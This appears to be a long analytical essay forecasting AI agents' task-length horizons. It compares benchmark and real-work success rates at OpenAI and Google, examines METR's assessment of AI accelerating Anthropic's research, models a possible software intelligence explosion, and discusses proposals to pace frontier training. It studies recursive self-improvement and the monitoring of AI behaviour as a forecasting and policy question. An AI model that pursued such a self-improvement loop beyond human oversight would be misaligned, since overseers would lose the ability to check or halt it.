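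So far, the expected slowdown is hard to see. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both changes may reflect the companies' adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. If it had given only a one-time lift, OpenAI's progress should have returned to its old pace, but the faster pace has stayed roughly constant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set a record of 174, above what the recent trend predicted. One score proves little, and the index measures general ability rather than task length. Still, anyone who thinks the gains are nearly exhausted has to explain why the scores' growth hasn't slowed yet.

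### Slower growth, or none?

The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours if compute growth slowed immediately. It assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months because the leading companies' compute grows fourfold a year, and that the two growth rates would fall in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
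|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 14 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 12 months | 2.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 1.3-fold (constant spending on better chips) | 19 months | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |

Slower growth in compute could therefore greatly lengthen the doubling time, but it would have to come soon to keep benchmark horizons below a month. The leading companies probably have a few years before they run out of chips to buy, and at the current pace month-long tasks are less than a year away. A slowdown matters more for harder targets, such as month-long tasks at 99% success, which would take 49 months instead of 32 with compute growing 2.5-fold.

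In this model, growth would continue even if compute stopped increasing. Researchers would run the same number of experiments each year and still find improvements, but ideas would get harder to find, so each doubling would take longer than the one before.

Companies or governments could also decide to stop the growth. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies agree on limits for their models and cross each one only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, Faisal reports. That delay shifts the whole curve by six weeks. If companies kept to a limit for ten years, the horizon could stay where it was, regardless of the cost of compute.

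If cost doesn't stop the growth, a real plateau would require both that long tasks give too little usable feedback for training and that skills learned on shorter tasks stop carrying over to longer ones. Neither has happened in software. Both are much easier to imagine in work such as managing people, where results arrive late. A plateau would appear last in benchmarks made of tasks that a program can score.

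## How far do benchmark results carry over to real work?

Most of the growth described so far was measured on tasks that testers designed for automatic scoring. Employers care more about how often an agent finishes the jobs their staff give it. OpenAI and Google have published figures on this from their own research departments, and the figures are far lower than the benchmark horizons. These results are the best current evidence that the short-horizon period could outlast the benchmarks.

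### How OpenAI scores its agents

In September 2026, OpenAI described a method for assessing its agents on real work rather than on a set test. Its researchers use the agents for whatever they are working on, and the company analyses the sessions afterwards. Another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would have taken as a proxy for the task's difficulty. The figures leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

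These choices make the figures less exact than METR's. Nobody timed a person on the same tasks, and the judge can be wrong. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common when the request was vague, so leaving them out may overstate how well the agents do. But somebody wanted these tasks done, and many depend on OpenAI's own code and systems.

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the success rates OpenAI published in November gives rough time horizons, assuming a typical task lies at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 hours for two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 for four-to-eight-hour ones). October's success rates were 46% on the shorter tasks and 35% on the longer ones, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of success by 0.63, from 0.85 to 0.54. Extending the curve back to even odds gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives 51 minutes for March, when the rates were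 23% and 13%.

The real-work horizon at OpenAI was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's new tasks. But it had more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months.

A change in what researchers delegate could produce a rise of that size by itself. Suppose nine in ten tasks were like writing the code that serves a finished model, where OpenAI's agents succeed 25% of the time, and one in ten were like monitoring a training run, where they succeed 79% of the time. The agents would succeed 30% of the time overall. If the monitoring share rose to four in ten, they would succeed 47% of the time without having improved.

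The mix of tasks did shift, but in ways that could both raise and lower the success rate. In January, researchers mostly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August all uses had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, which agents do well. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Heavy use probably lowers it too, because people who use agents freely will presumably try them on tasks that are unlikely to succeed. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day by November.

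The November figures also count a task as unassisted only if nobody stepped in, a stricter standard than most employees face. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If that held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, more than 26% succeeded with or without help. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, but others may just answer a question or pass on a change of mind. METR's original tasks avoid this problem because they are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a person. Most projects that take months do involve other people, so it isn't obvious whether an agent with a month-long horizon could do them without a manager or would need as much managing as an employee.

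High-level research planning accounts for a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, so the success rates provide little evidence of how well agents do it.

Changes in how OpenAI's researchers get technical help offer evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Troubleshooting a company's internal systems is messy work that requires local knowledge, and researchers seem to trust agents with a good deal of it.

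### Where the factors of 33 and 41 come from

Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them as passed or failed, and that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. Comparing horizons at 80% success, he puts the benchmark horizon of the best model on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

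This half of the comparison looks sound. The curve through OpenAI's two October results gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and the two companies' figures are similar. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved.

The benchmark half of the comparison is weaker because Naam uses time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct METR measurements. For the ratios of 33 and 41, he matched the models to those behind each company's internal data, which implies benchmark horizons of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google. The ratios of 133 and 177 use the best model from any company, so they reflect both the gap between benchmarks and real work and the gap between each company and the leader.

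The size of the gap at OpenAI depends a great deal on what goes into the comparison:

| Benchmark horizon used | Success rate | Benchmark | OpenAI's real work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on 1 September, converted from its index score | 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Matched models, converted from their index scores | 80% | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| Best public models on METR's new tasks, using Epoch AI's rule | 80% | 6.8 hours | 12 minutes | 34 |
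| Best public models on METR's new tasks | 50% | 27 hours | 2.2 hours | 12 |

Naam also gets ratios of 111 and 114 from the original *AI 2027* scenario. These are weaker evidence about benchmarks, because that scenario's chart showed faster growth than its own model produced.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the index may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some force because, for the best models, the conversion gives an 80% horizon about four times as long as METR's new tasks imply. If the conversion overstates the horizons of OpenAI's models by as much, the ratio of 33 falls to about 8.

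Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Its models lead the benchmarks, but it has published much less about how they perform inside the company, which Naam criticises. Such a lead could explain much of the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares like with like.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A benchmark task has a solution, or at least a target that its designers think somebody can reach. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, even on very short tasks. Impossible tasks have much less effect on the 50% horizon, which is a reason to trust the 12-fold gap more than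 the larger ones.

It is also unclear whose time OpenAI estimated. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows its systems, a "12-minute" task there could count as one to four hours on METR's scale. That difference alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7.

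Together, these corrections could eliminate the gap, though it would be surprising if all of them applied in full. Agents probably do worse at real work than on benchmarks, but nobody knows whether the true factor is closer to 3 or 30. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 3 means a delay of about six months, and a factor of 30 about a year and a half. AI would remain limited to short tasks only if the gap kept growing.

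### Is the gap growing?

The curves through OpenAI's March and October results support Naam's claim at 80% success, but much less at 50%. The table shows what the curves imply if every task was possible, and what they imply if 15% of tasks were impossible in both months. In the second case, the success rates refer only to the possible tasks.

| Assumption | Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
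|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Every task is possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% are impossible | 50% | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.1 months |
| 15% are impossible | 80% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7.3 months |

If every task was possible, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, while on METR's trend it would have nearly quadrupled. The gap at 80% would then have tripled, while the gap at 50% grew by only about half. If a modest share of the tasks were impossible, growth at 50% was almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, and growth at 80% was more than twice as fast as it would be if every task was possible.

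The 15% is only an illustration, and the 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate from results on tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. A judge that sometimes marks good work as failed would have the same effect as impossible tasks, and so would researchers handing over harder jobs as they came to trust the agents.

Still, progress at 80% reliability may really be slow, and that would matter. An agent that completes half its tasks is useful to a researcher who checks everything it does, but handing over a whole project requires much more reliability. There is little evidence that reliability on real work is improving quickly.

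### Messier and costlier tests

METR has also studied this gap by comparing tidier and messier tasks, using the same models and scoring for both. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a single mistake can't be undone. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. But their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

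None of METR's tasks was very messy. The average messiness score was about 3 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result shows that growth carries over from tidy tasks to slightly untidy ones, but not whether it carries over to the work most people usually do.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues compared cheap tasks with costlier ones. Results on the costlier tasks were closer to what OpenAI sees in its own work, but the doubling times were similar. This suggests that AI performs worse on costlier tasks but improves at the same rate, as it would if it lagged by a fixed amount of time. Benchmark designers prefer cheap tasks, which may explain part of the gap that Naam found.

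Comparisons between fields mostly show the same pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other groups' benchmarks. In science questions, contest maths and programming, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. A gap as large as Naam's can therefore exist between two sets of benchmarks without widening.

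Self-driving is the exception, with the horizon of Tesla's driving software growing by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Of the fields METR examined, driving is most like a deployed job, with an open-ended environment and serious consequences for rare errors. It is a single case and differs from office work in many ways, but if real work in general behaved like driving, benchmark horizons would double more than three times a year while real-work horizons doubled less than once. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, so even the driving data suggest that the limit to short tasks would be long-lasting rather than permanent.

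### Work that needs judgment

Some work is hard to put on a time scale. In METR's November tests, models did two tasks that call for judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

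Designing evaluations is a good test because METR's researchers do this work as their job and can recognize a useful evaluation without a scoring program. The work also resembles the parts of a long project that agents leave to people, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

Models have visibly improved within a year at this work, which people often name as a lasting human advantage. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would want to use, but the ratings show improvement either way.

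Nobody can turn that improvement into a doubling time, because going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might be most of the progress needed or a small part of it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. These results can't refute a forecast that judgment will lag for decades or one that it will catch up by 2028.

### When length hardly matters

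All of these comparisons assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. But in the "rising tides" study by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, success across many kinds of job falls only slightly as tasks get longer. On this view, AI improves at tasks of every length together, with no sharp divide between short and long ones.

Time horizons can mislead when a model's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's logistic curve, a model could have a 50% horizon of four hours and a β (the steepness of the curve) of only 0.2, compared with GPT-5's 0.8. Its 80% horizon would be 14 seconds, yet it would still complete 32% of tasks that take a working month. Raising its odds of success on every task by half would lift its 50% horizon from 4 hours to 30. Someone who looked only at horizons might be misled into thinking that the model was hopelessly unreliable and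 then, a few months later, that it had made a huge leap.

Both results can be right. METR's tasks come mostly from one field, where a task usually takes longer because it contains harder problems or more places to go wrong. Across many occupations, a long task may just involve more reading or writing, which adds little difficulty for a language model. Mixing occupations also weakens the overall link between length and success when short tasks in one job are hard for AI and long tasks in another are easy, even if length matters within each job. Standards differ as well, because a reviewer can accept a written report with flaws, whereas a single bug can make a program fail its tests.

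OpenAI's figures fall between these two patterns. The fitted β was about 1 in March and 0.66 in October, so success depended less on task length as the agents improved. Two points per month can't establish a trend, but a flattening curve would explain why the 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moved. It would also mean that a background rate of failure on tasks of any length is part of what holds agents back at work. More skill at long tasks wouldn't prevent those failures, but better instructions, access to the right files and better checking might.

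If the rising-tides result holds for most jobs, "short-horizon-only" describes AI poorly outside software, because agents would already complete some month-long tasks and fail at many ten-minute ones.

### A fixed lag or a growing gap

The two readings lead to very different dates. The table gives the time from October 2026 until agents at OpenAI could complete tasks of one working month on their own. The fixed-lag row assumes that real work keeps pace with METR's 3.6-month doubling time. The other rows extend the March-to-October trends, with and without impossible tasks.

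| Reading | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag behind benchmarks | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| March–October trend, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 1.9 years | 5 years |
| March–October trend, if every task is possible | 2.6 years | 14 years |

The choice of reading matters little at 50% success, because even in the slowest row agents complete half of their month-long tasks by mid-2029. At 80% success, the estimates range from under three years to fourteen, and only the fourteen-year estimate would make the limit to short tasks a lasting condition.

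The evidence better supports a fixed lag than a growing gap. Growth was similar on METR's cheap and costly tasks, on its tidier and messier ones, and in most of the fields it compared. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew only a little more slowly than the benchmark's. The case for a growing gap rests on one company's 80% figures over a few months and on the slow progress of self-driving. Naam is right that forecasters should stop treating benchmark hours as working hours, but his data cover too short a period and are too sensitive to the mix of tasks to show that the gap will keep growing.

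This applies to AI research, where agents work mostly in code and the people delegating to them are experts at using them. Agents start from a lower level on work with vaguer goals and might improve more slowly at it. The tests of judgment show that agents are improving at such work but can't measure how fast.

Another year of data from OpenAI would do much to settle the question. If the lag is fixed, its 80% horizon should reach nearly three hours by October 2027, whereas on the slowest trend it would still be under half an hour. The comparison would be much more informative if OpenAI ran each new model on the same sample of old requests, because a change in what researchers delegate could not then explain the result.

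## Does AI that does short research tasks hasten AI that does long ones?

OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the tasks that would take one of its researchers two to four hours. These tasks are part of making the next model. If the agents' help brings better models sooner, and those models can do longer tasks, then AI will be limited to short tasks for less time than it would be without that help.

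Ajeya Cotra adopted a version of this argument in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In 2020, the year of her biological anchors report, she had pictured transformative AI as a system that could do almost anything a remote scientific worker does. She now thought AI that automated most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the arrival of AI that could do the rest. Such research also suits training with quick feedback, since so much of it is coding and small experiments. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

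Tom Davidson built the same feedback into a 2023 model of AI "takeoff". His median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The estimate depended most on how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%. In the model, AI helps close that gap, because each newly automated research task speeds up work on algorithms and chips.

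The model's estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and the actual rate was 200%. Closing a thousandfold gap through algorithms alone would take 26 years at 30% and a little over six at 200%.

### An outside look at Anthropic

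Until recently, the evidence that AI speeds up AI research came mostly from AI companies. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

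METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. The public part of its evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

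METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without that extra help would be about 1.2. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

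Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it did so because the information could help competitors. METR adds that even people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

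The twofold figure is easier to examine, and it is somewhat fragile. It moves between 1.1 and 2.9 with different ways of analysing the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change of pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

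Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested two rival explanations for Anthropic's good year: the company had been behind on the index and was catching up, or it had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was much bigger. The compute data METR later saw counts against the explanation based on compute, but not against the one based on catching up. Epoch AI attributed the faster progress it had found by April 2026 to reasoning models, which people could have developed without help from AI.

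Still, the finding surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever speed-up AI provided in 2026, so halving it to estimate the length of the short-horizon period would count that speed-up twice. The assessment is more useful for estimating how slow the trend would be without AI's help. If the time horizon grows in proportion to the index, progress at 1.2 instead of 2 would lengthen the doubling time to six months. Going from 27 hours to one working month would then take 16 months instead of 9.5, and reaching a working year would take about three years instead of two. This rough estimate probably exaggerates the difference, because it applies one company's acceleration to a trend drawn from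 every leading company's models.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. She calculates the labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. To picture a tenfold uplift, she asks readers to imagine every researcher in a time warp, living through ten days of thinking, typing and talking for each day outside. Ten times as many staff would achieve much less than this speedup, because they would get in one another's way.

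The first step separates algorithms from training compute and adds their growth rates, as Whitfill and colleagues' model does. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capability. If total growth doubles from 1 to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

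Next, she assumes that finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments in equal measure:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times, which is how she gets her four- to ninefold uplift.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needs to be about tenfold, and says that substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic employees informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

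The assumption about experiment compute looks the weakest. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also run more experiments. Tadepalli argued in a late November post that Anthropic had a strong incentive to run more, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, using a formula from Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45.

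The table shows how much the required uplift depends on these choices. The last column assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic had 2.25 times as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, which would by itself raise the pace of algorithmic progress by 50%.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Equal weights (Cotra) | Labour weighted 0.55 (Greenblatt) | Equal weights, extra experiment compute |
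|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 9 | 7.4 | 4 |

Changing the weights has little effect on the required uplift. Extra experiments cut it by more than half, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many extra experiments the company ran.

A separate estimate starts from code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon paper but was giving a personal view, worked out what such a rise would imply:

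uplift = *M*^β

*M* is the growth in code output, and β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be about 3.2.

But AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' changes had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, near the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as a tool for diagramming a project, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, and thought it would take about 3.5 to double the overall pace of research.

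Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 and Cotra's is for the autumn, so both could be right if the uplift quadrupled in about half a year. Anthropic did get much better models in that time, but it seems more likely that the uplift was lower than ten and that extra experiments caused part of the acceleration.

Employees' own reports of how much AI helps them can't settle the question. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up across all of their work very unlikely. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

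Experiments that randomly assign people to different models are more trustworthy, and METR has begun to run them. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is large for a change of model. However, the pilot covered a single task with a numerical target, the kind of work where AI is strongest.

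### From task length to the share of research automated

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how much more of the research work AI can do each time its time horizon doubles. Neither Cotra's calculation nor Kwa's uses the time horizon.

The conversion needs a picture of how research hours divide among tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon *h* and none that is longer. Tadepalli also assumes that, beyond some length, the share of hours belonging to longer tasks follows a Pareto distribution, the pattern often used for large incomes. The share of research that only people can do is then

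human-only share = constant × *h*^(−*k*)

The tail index *k* measures how quickly long tasks become rare. Taking growth rates of both sides gives the paper's central formula:

rate at which the human-only share shrinks = *k* × growth rate of *h*

Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the human-only share of research by about 60%, to 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.40 of its previous value. If people still had to do half of all research, they would have to do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

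The estimate of *k* is uncertain, and the table shows what the low and high ends of Tadepalli's range would mean. The last column covers growth from a 27-hour horizon to one working month.

| *k* | Remaining work automated per doubling | Remaining work still left to people at one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 39% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 9% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3% |

The middle row would mean that AI able to do month-long tasks could automate nearly all research. I am wary of it because the estimate of *k* comes from the human times on 96 of METR's benchmark tasks, which METR chose partly because people could finish them in a reasonable time under test conditions. Real research includes projects that take months or years, so long tasks probably take up a larger share of the hours than they do in the benchmark, and *k* is probably lower.

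Assuming a sharp cut-off is also unrealistic, and Tadepalli counts a task as automated when the agent has only a 50% chance of finishing it.

Tadepalli then asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers, which the paper calls a software intelligence explosion. This takes two conditions. AI must take over new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work holds everything back. AI must also get cheaper to run fast enough, because a fixed stock of chips can't run enough AI researchers to cover more and more tasks. The paper expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1:

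capability return = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ ÷ ((1 − σ) × *g*_R)

efficiency return = *g*_ν ÷ *g*_R

The inputs are in the next table. Growth rates are in natural-log units per year, in which 0.69 is a doubling.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *g*ₕ, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| *s*, share of that growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| *k*, tail index | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
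| σ, how easily one research task can replace another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |
| *g*_R, growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| *g*_ν, growth in output per unit of compute on automated tasks | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |

The baseline capability return is about 3.5, well above 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result.

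Only the growth rate of the horizon enters the formula, so a gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the result unless it grew. If the horizon doubled every five months, as the 50% horizon in OpenAI's internal work seems to, the capability return would be about 3. If it doubled every 19 months, the slowest reading of OpenAI's 80% figures, the return would be about 0.8, and the human part of research would eventually stop the acceleration. Those 80% figures are fragile, but reliability on real work could determine whether the loop sustains itself.

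The paper's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and omits compute for experiments, which may be the biggest bottleneck. Tadepalli acknowledges this large gap.

### Does the loop have to sustain itself?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people. Davidson became much more confident in the first and moderately more confident in the second, which he thinks could still go either way.

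Davidson breaks the loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, since about two years of progress at the index's old pace was enough to produce a great deal of extra labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second link, where labour has to wait for experiments. Anthropic's acceleration counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too, but it doesn't test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

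METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a point *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises. But METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Davidson's distinction matters less than one might expect for the length of the short-horizon period. Suppose automation makes progress four times as fast and limited compute then prevents any further speed-up. The horizon would double every 0.9 months instead of every 3.6, and would go from 27 hours to a working year in under six months. A self-sustaining loop would get there only slightly sooner. Even if the loop added nothing from now on, benchmark horizons would reach a working month within a year on the present trend.

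It is harder to tell whether the loop helps with the things that keep agents to short tasks in real work. METR's twofold figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain. Research agents are good at tasks that a program can score, so they may mostly produce models that are even better at such tasks. AI would then speed up progress on benchmarks more than on messy work, and the gap between the two would grow.

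Such a lag seems most likely in research judgment. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Kwa quotes an April 2026 passage in which Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering and not in research judgment. People still choose the priorities at OpenAI, which expects the overall pace of research to lag behind measures such as code written or experiments run, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

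If judgment had taken up a fifth of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could get through the same mix of work at most five times as fast. A tenfold uplift requires that the work AI doesn't help with had taken up a tenth of the time or less. This is another reason to doubt that the uplift has reached tenfold, unless AI is helping with judgment more than the companies have described.

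The bottleneck is only partial, however. Kwa points out that if extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could never have more than doubled. It rose eightfold, so researchers presumably got some value from the extra code, perhaps by running experiments they would once have thought too much trouble. Trying many mediocre ideas can partly make up for not knowing which one is good, but only as long as there is compute to try them.

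AI's judgment may also catch up soon. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Holding back on purpose

The short-horizon period could also last because people choose to prolong it. The stronger the loop looks, the more reason companies and governments have to interrupt it.

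Some of the people calling for this run AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

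The waiting period directly targets the feedback loop, but it would prolong the short-horizon period by months at most. At the present pace, the horizon quadruples every 7.2 months. If each "much stronger" model has four times the horizon of the last, and all progress stops during the wait, the horizon would double every 4.6 to 5.1 months and reach one working month in 12 or 13 months instead of 9.5. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the older models during the wait. A government could hold the horizon down for much longer by using the power to block training.

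A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead. Anthropic said in June that it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, which Tom's Hardware thought would never happen. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, but neither company has stopped.

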